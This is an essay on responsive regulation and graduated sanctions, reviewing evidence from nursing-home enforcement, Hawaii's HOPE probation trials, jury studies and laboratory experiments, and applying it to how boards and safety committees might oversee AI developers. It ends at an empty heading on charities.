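Scott gives Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 as an example of a well-structured pyramid. If a shop advertises misleading prices, the regulator first explains the rules and advises the shop how to follow them. If the shop carries on, it gets a warning. The regulator can then issue a compliance notice, which is a formal order to correct the fault, and after that seek a written undertaking to comply. The next step is a prohibition order, which forbids the practice, followed by a fixed payment notice, which demands a set sum of money. Criminal prosecution is at the top. Consumers may also sue for damages.

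Higher levels aren't necessarily more painful for every firm. A large retailer might prefer a fixed payment to an order that stops a profitable practice. Scott also notes that some organizations find bad publicity more punishing than a fine. So an overseer that wants each step to put more pressure on a developer has to know what that developer most wants to avoid.

Nursing-home regulation is an example of how much regulators can do near the base of the pyramid. Australia introduced a new system in 1987, according to Gibson, Turrell and Jenkins in *Regulation and Reform*. Inspectors discussed a draft report with the home and negotiated an "agreed action plan" to correct the faults they had found. They might return over the next month or two to check whether the home was carrying out the plan, and then they left it alone for a year or two. A home could therefore have several chances to comply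 within a single inspection.

When a firm complies, the regulator should move back down the pyramid. Scholz argued that forgiveness gives the firm a better reason to cooperate in future, because otherwise it would gain nothing by reforming. Braithwaite put more weight on building a commitment to comply. Baldwin and Black point out that moving down can be difficult, since a punishment may damage the relationship that persuasion depends on. This is an argument for conditions that end automatically when the developer meets a stated test, so that it doesn't have to win back the trust of directors it has quarreled with.

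### Why the pyramid spread

Many regulators have adopted some version of the pyramid. In *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, Ivec and Braithwaite (2015) describe dozens of applications, in areas including tax collection, civil aviation, gene technology and food safety. They do not evaluate whether these succeeded, and they note that it is hard to tell whether an agency was practicing the theory or merely endorsing it.

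The pyramid might have spread for reasons unrelated to its results. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that it appealed to regulators because it gave a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they wanted. Scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation when it was fashionable to treat business regulation as a technical rather than a political matter. Mascini argues that the literature reduced a broad theory to its pyramid and neglected the moral and political questions that had been central to Ayres and Braithwaite's work.

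A committee overseeing AI developers could likewise spend years refining a graduated set of conditions and delays without anyone asking who gave it the right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

### Will the two sides meet again?

Tit for tat depends on repeated dealings, and Baldwin and Black warn that in some industries regulators and firms don't meet often enough. Overseers of AI developers may have more contact with them than Australian inspectors had with nursing homes, even though developers release few major models compared with the products most regulators see. OpenAI alone had three major models at or near release between June and September 2026.

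The more serious difficulty is that some releases matter far more than others. If managers think one model will put them permanently ahead of their rivals, they may not care much how the overseer treats the next one. That model is like the $3 million project in Scholz's game. If a firm gains more from cheating once than it would lose from any later penalty, the promise of future cooperation can't deter it.

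An overseer can reduce this problem by dividing a release into several decisions, such as whether to allow testing with outside users, limited access and general access. The two sides then deal with each other more often, and less depends on each decision. The overseer still needs a severe sanction in case the developer skips a stage.

### Can the overseer see what the developer is doing?

A regulator can't respond to misconduct it doesn't know about. Baldwin and Black studied enforcement at Britain's environment department, whose responsibilities included sea fishing. Inspectors could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system relied on fishermen to report their own catches, and many underreported them.

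AI overseers also rely heavily on what developers tell them. Tit for tat rewards concealment if a developer that admits a fault gets a delay while one that hides the same fault gets approval. Nursing home inspectors could walk around the building and talk to residents. An overseer of an AI developer would need comparable access to test results and the staff who ran the tests.

A committee inside the company may have an advantage here because its members can question employees and see confidential work, but they need a right to that information.

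### Is there time to escalate?

The pyramid also assumes that the overseer can tolerate the failure of the first few steps. If each of four steps takes three weeks, a developer that ignores them all gains twelve weeks, which is a long time in this industry.

Firms may use the delay deliberately. The political scientists Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that if a regulator negotiates over enforcement, a firm that could afford to comply at once can still have good reason to wait, because waiting postpones the expense and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that penalties should rise while the firm holds out. That works only if the penalties rise quickly enough to cancel what the firm gains by waiting.

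Speed matters even more when the harm is permanent. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can usually withdraw access later, as Anthropic had to do with Mythos in June 2026. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy and run the model, and the company can't recall those copies. Even withdrawing a hosted model can come too late if someone has already used it to cause serious harm.

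Baldwin and Black conclude that a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels of the pyramid when a risk is potentially catastrophic. Gradual escalation suits a fault that gets a little worse each week, but not a single decision that nobody can reverse.

### Could the overseer use its most severe power?

Some top sanctions are too harmful to be credible threats, such as revoking a major utility's license, an example Baldwin and Black give. Regulators may also hold back because they lack evidence, fear the political consequences or expect courts and politicians not to support them.

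An overseer that has never used its greatest power is vulnerable the first time it does. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a single legal defeat or political retreat could destroy a regulator's reputation. OpenAI's board suffered such a defeat when Altman returned in 2023. But the federal government's removal of Mythos is evidence that a government, at least, can use a drastic power against a leading developer.

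Braithwaite later limited his claim that a more severe top sanction makes the lower levels work better. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014), he considered research on resistance to governments by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent wing made a nonviolent movement less effective. He concluded that these findings refuted the benign big gun as a general theory of how people influence each other.

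The exception concerns violence, and blocking a model is not violent. Still, the evidence gives reason to doubt that severity always helps. An overseer needs the support of employees and the public to keep a block in place, and it may lose that support if its most severe sanction looks unjustified.

### Firms that don't respond

Baldwin and Black argue that when competition influences a company more than its regulator does, working up through every level of the pyramid is wasteful, and it may be better to find out why the company is failing to comply. Braithwaite accepted part of this criticism. In his revised version, as they summarize it, the regulator still negotiates first, but the next step depends on the firm. A firm that wants to comply gets more negotiation, and one that responds mainly to costs faces deterrence. If a firm is incompetent or irrational, the regulator stops it from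 operating.

An AI developer may be all of these at once. Its managers may sincerely want to make a model safe but also fear losing customers to a rival, and they may not know how to fix the fault. A delay addresses the last problem only if the developer has some idea of what to repair. If nobody knows how to make the model reliable, the overseer may face the same decision after a ninety-day delay.

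Overseers can also interfere with each other. Several bodies regulated animal feed and cattle diseases in Britain, and Baldwin and Black describe how firms with several regulators may become unsure who wants what from them. OpenAI's managers may have to deal with a safety committee, two boards, a state attorney general and the federal government. A delay imposed by one of these overseers puts less pressure on managers if they think another will approve the release.

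But having several overseers can also make escalation easier. Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair proposed a pyramid in which industry bodies and companies, as well as the state, can impose sanctions. If one body has no suitable sanction, another may. A safety committee that has run out of options could refer a developer to the attorney general, if the committee's rules allow it to share what it knows.

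### When tit for tat provokes resistance

Some people respond to punishment by becoming less cooperative. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that a tit-for-tat strategy is most likely to work when the law matches people's own moral views. People need to support what the law requires, accept the authority of whoever made it and agree about who deserves blame. Otherwise, they may see a sanction as an abuse of power. He draws this hypothesis from earlier theories and field studies, not from an experiment.

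Employees of an AI company might agree that a dangerous model needs more work but not accept that a few part-time directors should decide when it is ready. They might also think it unfair to punish their company for a fault its rivals share. An overseer could lower the risk of a revolt by agreeing on the tests with the technical staff before anyone knows whether a model will fail them.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whose criticism Baldwin and Black discuss, objects that responsive regulation bases punishment on how cooperative a firm is rather than how much harm it has done. A cooperative firm that causes widespread damage may therefore be treated more leniently than an obstinate one that does something minor.

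Scott replies that regulators can publish their enforcement policies and practices, so that firms know what to expect. This doesn't fully answer Yeung, because a cooperative developer can still have a dangerous model. For AI, the expected harm should determine the lowest level at which the overseer may start, and the developer's cooperation should matter only above that level.

### Overseers inside the company

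Ayres and Braithwaite wrote mainly about governments, which can fine a firm or take away its license. A company's safety committee usually has neither power, so its pyramid lacks most of the middle levels.

Scott reports that Britain's prisons inspectorate, ombudsman and National Audit Office had no formal power to punish the public bodies they found at fault. They improvised a pyramid by giving advice and sometimes warnings, then drawing media attention to the organizations that had broken the rules. He doesn't recommend this as a model, because a regulator with real sanctions is better placed. But it shows why the right to publish matters so much to a committee with few other powers. If the committee has to keep its findings confidential, it can't escalate from warnings to publicity.

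An internal overseer may also become too close to the people it oversees. The survey of 96 Australian agencies found that regulators were less likely to prosecute when they dealt with few firms in one industry, and when the same inspectors saw the same firms regularly. A committee that oversees a single company is an extreme case. Frequent contact helps the two sides cooperate, but Ayres and Braithwaite recognized that it also makes it easier for the firm to capture the regulator, which then starts to serve the firm's interests.

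Ayres and Braithwaite proposed including a third party, such as a union or an environmental group, that would see all the regulator's information, take part in negotiations and be able to sue if the regulator failed to act. Braithwaite still considers this essential and warns that without a third party, money will corrupt regulation. Critics cited by Baldwin and Black reply that such groups could become shadow regulators, and that people would argue over whom they represent. For an AI developer, an independent testing organization might fill this role, though it would need funding that doesn't depend on the developer's approval.

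### When to start near the top

Under the pyramid, an overseer should normally start with persuasion but can skip it for good reason, the strongest being irreversible harm. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought the regulator should make it impossible for a firm to commit an offense that is too profitable for any penalty to deter. Both reasons could apply to publishing the weights of a model that has failed a test for dangerous capabilities, so the overseer should block publication first and negotiate afterward.

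Regulators can also have good reason to start strictly when they are unsure how firms will behave. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who used an "inversed" pyramid when they introduced new energy-efficiency requirements. They became more flexible once they knew how firms were behaving and whether those firms were willing to comply. The account doesn't compare these regulators with others who began gently, so it shows the approach is workable but not that it produces better results.

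An AI overseer could do the same with a hosted model by limiting access to a small group of testers and widening it as evidence accumulates. This is a severe restriction at the start, but it harms the developer much less than a permanent block, and the developer has a reason to produce the evidence, since wider access brings more customers. The overseer would have to say in advance what evidence it wants. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether it is making progress, and the restriction may last because nobody on the committee wants to take responsibility for lifting it.

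## Experiments on whether severe penalties are applied less often

An overseer who plans to begin with a strict measure has to be willing to impose it. The case for graduated tools depends on two claims, both of which researchers have tested. The first is that people hold back from severe penalties. Most tests of this have been in criminal law, where Andreoni's model predicts that jurors will want more proof before they convict someone who faces a heavier punishment. The second is that offenders behave better under small, prompt sanctions than under rare, heavy ones.

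### Mock jurors

Psychologists tested for this effect in jurors before Andreoni wrote. Kerr (1978), in *Severity of prescribed penalty and mock jurors' verdicts*, asked 449 undergraduates to act as individual jurors and varied the penalty for the offense. Fewer of them convicted when the penalty was heavier. When he fitted their verdicts to an existing model of how jurors decide, he also found that they wanted more evidence of guilt if the penalty was severe.

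Kerr acknowledged that earlier experiments had given little support to the idea, and he blamed one failure on the scale participants had used to answer. But in four experiments that later researchers reported in 1994, mock jurors were no less likely to vote guilty when the penalty was more severe, even though the penalties ranged from a few years in prison to life. The jurors seemed to understand the charges and the sentences, so confusion probably doesn't explain the result.

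People may be less willing to find someone guilty when they don't choose the penalty. Kaplan and Krupa (1986), in *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts*, varied who chose the penalty, how severe it was and how strong the evidence was in an experiment with 215 students. They found that severe penalties can reduce guilty verdicts when someone else controls the punishment. A board that can only fire the chief executive is in a similar position to those jurors, because it can't choose a lighter penalty either. A committee with several tools could find a serious fault and still impose a small sanction.

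The mixed results from these experiments are weak evidence either way about real decisions, because students who read about an imaginary crime know that nobody will go to prison.

### London juries and the death penalty

Real juries in London convicted more often after penalties became lighter. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) uses records from the Old Bailey, the city's criminal court, from 1772 to 1871. England abolished the death penalty for different offenses at different times. The study therefore compares the change in the conviction rate for an offense that had just stopped being capital with the change for other offenses over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that made juries harsher toward all defendants at once.

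*Fitting the punishment to the crime* (American Economic Association, 2018) reports that abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, and that the increase lasted.

The American Revolution provided a second test. Before the war, 75% of sentences sent convicts to America. The war stopped this, so courts began to use prison instead, and the chance of conviction rose by about 5 percentage points. This result is less secure because it simply compares the years before and after, and much else changed in London when the war began.

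Removing the most extreme penalty had the larger effect. If overseers react as those jurors did, giving a board some alternative to firing the chief executive could change its decisions far more than shortening a ninety-day delay to sixty days.

The 22 points may overstate the effect on other crimes, because England may have abolished the death penalty first for the crimes on which juries were already refusing to convict. Victims who had been unwilling to see a thief hanged may also have started to prosecute, and the change in the mix of cases could have affected the figure. The study covers only verdicts, so it can't show whether hanging deterred fewer thieves than prison did.

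### Stealing from a charity

In a laboratory, economists can set both the penalty and the quality of the evidence. Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, paired 144 participants. One member of each pair could steal 2,400 points, worth €4.80, that the researchers had set aside for a children's charity. The other acted as a judge, who saw only whether the money was gone and could then impose a fine.

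Every participant faced four situations, which combined a fine of 1,200 or 3,600 points with good or bad evidence. With good evidence, the money could disappear only through theft. With bad evidence, it also disappeared half the time when nobody had taken it, so the judge might fine an innocent person. These are the choices people made when they had to decide without knowing what the other side would do:

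| | Fine of 1,200 points | Fine of 3,600 points |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence: judges who punished | 86% | 83% |
| Good evidence: participants who stole | 17% | 8% |
| Bad evidence: judges who punished | 58% | 31% |
| Bad evidence: participants who stole | 78% | 44% |

When the judges couldn't be sure of the theft, the share who punished fell by nearly half as the fine tripled. The size of the fine made almost no difference if they could be sure.

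Most of that fall probably came from the judges having a better reason to let people go, not from reluctance. The larger fine put off many thieves, so missing money was more likely to be an accident. To separate the two causes, the researchers asked half the judges what they would do for every possible number of thieves among the twelve people in the room. If nine of the twelve had stolen, 79% of the judges would have imposed the small fine and 76% the large one. If four had stolen, which made theft and accident equally likely, 18 of 34 judges would have imposed the small fine and 14 of 33 the large one. Severity alone therefore reduced the share of judges who would punish by about 4 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

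Someone who counted only the fines in this experiment would have mistaken successful deterrence for reluctance to punish. A committee's unused veto is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the veto may have worked as a deterrent or the committee may have been unwilling to use it.

The judges' behavior did weaken the larger fine, though. Some participants could make their decision to steal depend on how many judges would punish. If seven of the twelve judges had punished whatever the fine, tripling it would have cut theft in this group from 34% to 12%. Because fewer judges were willing to impose the large fine, theft fell only to 27%. (These participants stole much less than the ones in the table did under the same rules, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

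The large fine may also have reduced stealing only because people overestimated how often judges would impose it. At the punishment rates in the table, a thief would have gained about 650 points on average under the small fine and about 1,100 under the large one, yet fewer people stole under the large fine. The participants whom the researchers asked to guess expected five judges in twelve to impose the large fine, but on average fewer than four did. If those guesses had been right, stealing would have gained a thief an average of about 825 points under the small fine and 650 under the large one.

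The participants faced each situation only once. An AI developer that deals with the same committee for years has time to learn how reluctant it is to impose severe penalties, and a threat that relies on the developer underestimating that reluctance will then stop working.

### Small sanctions can be worse than none

Experiments on the people who face penalties are less favorable to milder tools. In two that Feess and his co-authors summarize, Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair (2012) and Khadjavi (2015), participants could steal from each other, and small sanctions deterred theft less than no sanction at all. A small penalty may weaken people's own reasons for behaving well. If a committee charged a small fee for late safety reports, managers who used to feel embarrassed about lateness might start to treat the fee as the price of being late.

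Other games more closely resemble looking after a shared resource. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone, and players can pay to fine those who contribute little. Ambrus and Greiner (2012) compared different levels of fine and found that groups did worst with the middle level. Players seldom used low fines, so they spent little on punishment, and high fines led them to contribute much more. Middle-level fines did little to limit spending on punishment or to raise contributions.

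This seems to weaken the case for giving overseers a mid-level power, but the experiment tested only a single level of sanction, used alone. In the enforcement pyramid, a mid-level sanction is backed by the threat of a harsher one, which players in a game with only one level of fine don't face.

### Short jail terms in Hawaii

Hawaii tried rising sanctions on real offenders. People on probation stay out of prison as long as they follow certain rules, such as not using drugs. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) write in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* that officers in ordinary probation test for drugs too seldom and let many violations pass. When a sanction does come, it may be months or years in prison.

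The officers were lenient because having someone's probation revoked required a report of several pages, often about a long string of violations, which could take hours to write. In 2004 a judge, Steven Alm, started a program called HOPE (Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement), in which the officer instead filled in a two-page form about a single recent violation and faxed it to the judge. Most hearings took place within 72 hours, and the average hearing lasted less than seven minutes. The offender typically went to jail for a few days, and for longer after further violations. Judges could still revoke probation.

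HOPE also made many other changes. Judges warned each participant in open court about what would happen if they broke the rules. New participants took about six drug tests a month instead of one, at random times, and those who kept failing had to enter treatment.

The form is the best evidence in these studies that people use a sanction more when it takes less effort. Officers could always seek revocation, but they could report every violation only once reporting was quick. This supports the first half of the case for graduated tools, which is that overseers would use them.

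The Hawaii researchers also reported large improvements in conduct. They randomly assigned 330 people to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation, according to CrimeSolutions, a federal database of program evaluations. National Institute of Justice figures show that, over a year, HOPE participants missed 9% of their appointments and failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 23% and 46% for people on ordinary probation. Hawken and Kleiman estimated that the program cost about $1,400 extra per person per year and saved more than $6,000 by reducing imprisonment.

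In an earlier pilot with sanctions that increased with each violation, about 48% of participants broke the rules at least once in the first year, 32% at least twice and 22% at least three times. After each violation, about a third of those who had got that far did not offend again. This steady share is hard to interpret because longer jail terms may have added nothing, or may have helped just enough to offset the greater difficulty of deterring people who had already ignored two sanctions.

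### Four states try to repeat the result

By January 2015, 28 states were using HOPE or a similar program. The National Institute of Justice had meanwhile paid for a larger trial, in which Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or to ordinary probation. Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that reviews trials of social programs, compares the results with Hawaii's:

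| | Hawaii: HOPE | Hawaii: ordinary probation | Four states: HOPE | Four states: ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of follow-up | 12 months | 12 months | 21 months | 21 months |
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 26% | 22% |

Chance could explain the small difference in arrests in the four states, and revocation was slightly more common under HOPE. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), concluded that HOPE worked as well as ordinary probation but no better, and cost more.

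HOPE participants in the four states did better on a drug test a year after joining, although only 149 people from the two groups took it. They also had more recorded violations, perhaps partly because closer supervision catches more of them. So the program may have reduced the behavior that officers tested for without reducing crime. An AI developer could likewise learn to pass a committee's tests while its models remained just as dangerous in untested ways.

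Chance is one possible reason the Hawaii result did not carry over. Straight Talk on Evidence cites an analysis of 43 large medical trials, 72% of which failed to repeat the good results of the smaller trials that had inspired them. The Hawaii result was statistically strong, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a borderline finding, but the true effect could still have been much smaller than the measured one.

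Ordinary probation may also have been worse in Hawaii. In the comparison groups, 47% of people in Hawaii and 44% in the four mainland states had a new arrest, but the mainland researchers followed people for nearly twice as long. If the mainland groups were getting into trouble more slowly, HOPE had less to improve there. Similarly, a new sanction will probably achieve more with a developer whose overseers have been ignoring faults than with one whose managers already fix most of them.

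Not every court could easily copy Hawaii's program, either. It needed judges, lawyers, police and jail staff to be available at short notice, and Hawaii's probation officers had unusually good training. Hawken and Kleiman warned in their original report that a less skillful version might not succeed. But they found no sign that the results depended on Alm himself, since other judges in Hawaii did equally well.

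There is little evidence that poor execution explains the results. CrimeSolutions reports that each of the four sites met the researchers' basic standard on at least nine of the program's eleven parts. *The implementation of the honest opportunity probation with enforcement demonstration field experiment* (Zajac, Dawes and Arsenault, 2020) describes the results as null or even harmful despite this. However, a site could meet the standard on most parts and still fail on an important one, and not all of the sites held hearings quickly.

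Some supporters think the trial tested the wrong thing. A commentary called *HOPE Probation* argues that the researchers confused HOPE with a wider group of programs that also use swift and certain sanctions. That may be a fair point about the label, but supporters can raise this objection after any disappointing trial. It would be more convincing if they had named HOPE's essential features beforehand.

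The long-term evidence from Hawaii is also mixed. Hawken, Kulick and colleagues (2016), in *HOPE II*, found that after ten years, people in the original pilot had faced fewer new criminal charges than their comparison group. In the randomized trial, HOPE's advantage shrank considerably over 76 months. By then, about 35% of the comparison group had moved into HOPE, so the two groups' treatment was no longer very different.

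The two trials suggest that a program of small, prompt sanctions can work very well in one place, but there is little reason to expect the same improvement everywhere.

### Severity, certainty and speed

Even in Hawaii, it is unclear whether milder sanctions caused the improvement, because HOPE also increased the speed and certainty of sanctions and added warnings and treatment. Certainty is the chance that a violation leads to a sanction, and it depends on both detection and the willingness to act.

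Hawken and Kleiman found that when judges initially gave jail terms of different lengths for a first violation, the longer terms did not improve compliance. This suggests that adding a few days to a short jail term achieves little, but it doesn't show that a warning letter would have worked as well as jail.

They credit HOPE's success largely to certainty and speed. In their view, crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond better to a mild punishment they expect soon than to a severe one that may never come. This argument applies better to methamphetamine users than to AI companies, whose managers plan launches months ahead and employ lawyers to estimate the chance of a sanction.

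Laboratory participants also had time to calculate, but they behaved differently. Friesen (2012) had participants choose between paying to comply with a regulation and risking an inspection and a fine. Raising the fine deterred them more than an equivalent increase in the chance of being fined. In an experiment about speeding, DeAngelo and Charness (2012) found that people broke the rules less when they were unsure how likely punishment was. Neither result fits the idea that predictable, mild sanctions always work best.

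An overseer could make its decisions faster and more certain without new powers, for instance by promising a verdict on each model within a week and blocking every one that failed a published test. But it is hard to sanction every violation when each sanction is a major undertaking. Hawaii's judges could punish every detected violation because a hearing took minutes and the sentence lasted days. If they had tried to revoke probation every time, they would soon have run out of court time and prison cells. On this view, the main advantage of a milder sanction is that an overseer can impose it every time.

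Even mild sanctions can overwhelm an overseer that starts with too many cases. Hawken and Kleiman explain that when many people break the rules at once, officers and courts can't respond to them all, so each violation is less likely to be punished and even more people offend. HOPE avoided this by starting with 35 people and growing to 1,500 over four years. If a committee required forty fixes in its first month, a developer could learn that missed deadlines have no consequences. Requiring only three, which the committee had time to check, might show the developer that deadlines are enforced.

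### Jurors and probation officers compared with a board

The people who decided on punishments in these studies had little to lose. The judges in the charity experiment received the same pay whatever they decided. An Old Bailey juror might have felt guilty about a man's death, but his livelihood didn't depend on the defendant. Hawaii's probation officers avoided some paperwork by letting violations pass, but probationers couldn't get them fired.

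Unlike jurors, an AI company's directors may lose their seats or have to keep working with managers who resent them. The jury studies therefore cover only one of a board's reasons to hold back, which is doubt about whether the fault is real or serious enough. The charity experiment suggests that this reluctance largely disappears when the evidence is good. A committee that hesitates for this reason needs better access to test results more than it needs new sanctions.

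For the other reasons, the closest evidence comes from games in which players pay to punish each other. According to the review by Feess and colleagues, Carpenter (2007) found that people punish less as punishing becomes more expensive. Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate against those who had fined them, and punishment fell sharply. These were laboratory games, and directors have legal duties that may make them more willing to act. But the results make it plausible that fear of retaliation discourages overseers from acting even when they are sure of the facts.

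If so, a milder sanction will help only to the extent that it provokes milder retaliation. A two-week delay might cause some grumbling, or it might set off the same fight as a block if the two weeks included a rival's launch and managers thought the committee would ask for more time later. None of these experiments varied both the size of the sanction and the size of the revenge, so they can't show which reaction is more likely.

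## Regulators that began with one drastic sanction and were later given lesser ones

Unlike participants in an experiment, regulators have to deal with the lasting problems their sanctions cause. Several regulators once had few options between imposing one drastic sanction and letting an offender off. Lawmakers later gave them milder tools, for much the same reasons that people now propose such tools for overseers of AI developers. Four of these reforms have been in force long enough to have a track record.

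| Who is overseen | Drastic power | Lesser tools added | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nursing homes | Expulsion from Medicare and Medicaid | Fines, temporary managers, ordered repairs, wider payment bans | 1995 |
| US charities | Loss of tax exemption | Taxes on insiders who take too much | 1996 |
| US drug manufacturers | Withdrawal of a drug's approval | Orders to run studies and change labels | 2008 |
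| EU member states | Suspension of voting and other rights | Suspension of EU funds | 2021 |

Lawmakers who add sanctions usually change other rules at the same time, so it is easier to establish whether regulators used the new sanctions than whether those sanctions made regulated organizations behave better.

### Nursing homes when expulsion was the only federal penalty

Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older Americans and people on low incomes, paid about half of the country's nursing home costs in the 1980s. The government could expel a home from the programs for breaking federal standards, but it had no lesser penalty in use until August 1986. Expulsion usually put a home out of business, which forced frail residents to move.

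*Enforcing Compliance with Federal Standards*, a chapter of a 1986 Institute of Medicine report, traces regulators' leniency to the start of Medicare. Nearly 6,000 nursing homes had applied to join by December 1966, but only 740 fully met the standards by July 1967. Strict enforcement would have left many patients without care, so the government admitted another 3,210 homes that it judged in "substantial compliance."

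Federal records show 159 expulsions from 1980 to 1984, among roughly 15,000 nursing homes. State officials reported 129 in 1983 alone, so the federal count may be too low, but even the higher figure is less than 1% of homes in a year. Yet failing a single basic condition was grounds for starting expulsion, and the federal agency in charge estimated that 5% of skilled nursing homes, and almost 15% of homes that offered less intensive care, would fail at least one condition in each of three consecutive inspections.

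The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined how bad nursing homes stayed in Medicare and Medicaid. Its report *Medicare and Medicaid* (1987) covered 26 homes with many repeated faults. At 15 of them, a total of 26 inspections had found faults serious enough to disqualify the home, but only three of those inspections led to expulsion.

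Under a 1974 rule, homes could not keep their certification if they repeated the same faults without a good excuse. The auditors identified 49 inspections after which officials should have applied this rule, and found that they had not applied it properly after any of them. Federal and state officials explained that expulsion was too severe a penalty for most repeated faults. Some also expected to lose on appeal, although they couldn't name a case where that had happened.

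Inspectors recorded the faults, and officials renewed the certification anyway and told auditors why. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about the committees that oversee AI developers. Although officials were reluctant to expel homes, the threat of expulsion had some effect. After 21 of the 23 inspections that found disqualifying faults but didn't lead to expulsion, the home fixed enough of them to stay in the program. The improvements didn't always last, and seven of the 15 homes later had disqualifying faults again.

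### Conditions and fines that many states did not use

Before the reform, regulators could already approve a nursing home conditionally, by certifying it with a cancellation date. The certification would expire on that date unless the home had corrected its faults. Federal guidelines told states to include such a date whenever they asked a home for a plan of correction. Of the 28 state directors who answered a question about these dates in the Institute of Medicine's survey, 21 said they seldom or never used them, and 16 called them ineffective.

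The clause had two weaknesses. A home could avoid cancellation by documenting "effort and progress," and if it made none, the state had to begin expulsion proceedings. The condition was therefore credible only to the extent that homes believed the state would expel them.

Many states also had milder sanctions under their own licensing laws. The National Academies chapter gives these figures for 1983:

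| State sanction | States that had it | States that used it | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 26 | 13 | 900 |
| Suspension of all admissions | 32 | 15 | 96 |
| Court-appointed receiver | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| License revocation | 44 | 15 | 59 |

Fines were much more common than revocations, as advocates of graduated tools would expect. But half of the states that could impose fines imposed none that year. States with larger inspection budgets, special enforcement training and more sanctions to choose from tended to use sanctions more. The Institute's committee acknowledged that causation might run the other way, since states that favor strict enforcement may be more willing to fund it and to pass laws that allow it.

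The committee still recommended that the federal government and every state have the same set of lesser sanctions. It particularly liked a ban on new admissions, which hurts the home far more than it hurts the people the regulator is trying to protect. The home loses more money each week the fault continues, but it keeps its income from current residents, and they can stay where they are. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer might be a ban on signing up new customers for a model while existing customers keep their access.

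The committee also wanted inspectors to stop advising homes with problems, because it thought years of consultation had made the inspectors too forgiving. Australian inspectors, by contrast, negotiated an action plan with each home.

### What happened after the nursing home reform

Congress passed the nursing home reform in 1987, but regulators could not use most of the new sanctions until July 1995. An official blamed the delay on controversy over the rules and the number of public comments. The final system sorted faults into twelve categories by how badly they could hurt residents and how many residents they affected. Regulators could order training or repairs for milder faults and impose fines of up to $10,000 a day for the worst. A home that had not corrected its faults within three months automatically lost payment for new admissions, and after six months the government had to expel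 it from Medicare and Medicaid.

In GAO's *Nursing Homes* (1999), auditors followed 74 homes in four states. They chose homes with serious or lasting problems, so the results do not describe nursing homes in general.

| Sanction | Notices sent to the 74 homes | Sanctions that never took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on payment for new admissions | 176 | 97 |
| Fine | 115 | 78 |
| Expulsion | 44 | 31 |

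Regulators used the new tools, at least as threats. Most of the payment bans that never took effect lapsed because the home corrected its faults before the deadline. But 69 of the 74 homes later broke the rules again and were sanctioned again, some of them six or seven times.

In each home's first inspection after July 1995, inspectors found that 28% of homes nationally had harmed residents or put them at risk of death or serious injury. The share was 27% in the most recent inspections the auditors examined. Two in five of the homes with these faults in the first inspection had faults at least as serious in the last one.

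The grace period explains much of this. A home usually had 30 to 60 days to correct a fault before the state referred it for a sanction, and then another 15 to 20 days before the sanction began. An owner could save money by neglecting residents for most of the year, correct the faults after an inspection, and pay no penalty. An AI developer would have the same incentive if the only consequence of a fault were having to fix it by a deadline once someone noticed.

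Congress had intended fines to solve this problem, because regulators could fine a nursing home for every day of a violation even if it had since complied. But a home that appealed did not have to pay until its case ended, and the government had too few hearing examiners. More than 700 cases were waiting by February 1999. One Texas chain appealed 62 of its 76 fines. As in Hawaii's probation system, a sanction that looked simple to impose could create more cases than officials were able to process.

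States rarely used some of the other new tools, including temporary managers. Officials in three of the four states said they had no pool of people qualified for that role. An AI company's safety committee could have similar trouble if its charter let it appoint an outside engineer to supervise repairs but nobody had found a suitable one in advance.

Even expulsion could benefit a bad home, because a home that rejoined Medicare got a clean record. GAO later reported that the agency changed this rule in January 2000. The agency also began to require immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. Nevertheless, according to the full title of GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007), these efforts "Have Not Deterred Some Homes from Repeatedly Harming Residents."

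By then, regulators were choosing small fines. MDedge reported that the median was between $350 and $500 a day, when they could have charged $3,000, and that about half of the nursing homes in the 2007 study cycled in and out of compliance. The agency said it would ask Congress for more power to collect fines before appeals ended. Its acting head, Leslie Norwalk, doubted that larger fines would help much, according to California Healthline's *Report Finds Federal Penalties for Nursing Homes Inadequate*.

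This evidence does not establish that the 1987 law failed overall. The law also changed the standards, so that inspectors judged the care residents received instead of the home's capacity to provide it, and homes may have improved in response long before the new sanctions arrived. Inspectors did not have to grade the severity of faults before July 1995, so the later figures cannot be compared with earlier ones. In those later figures, serious faults stayed about as common throughout the first three years in which regulators had the full set of sanctions.

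### Charities and the tax on insiders

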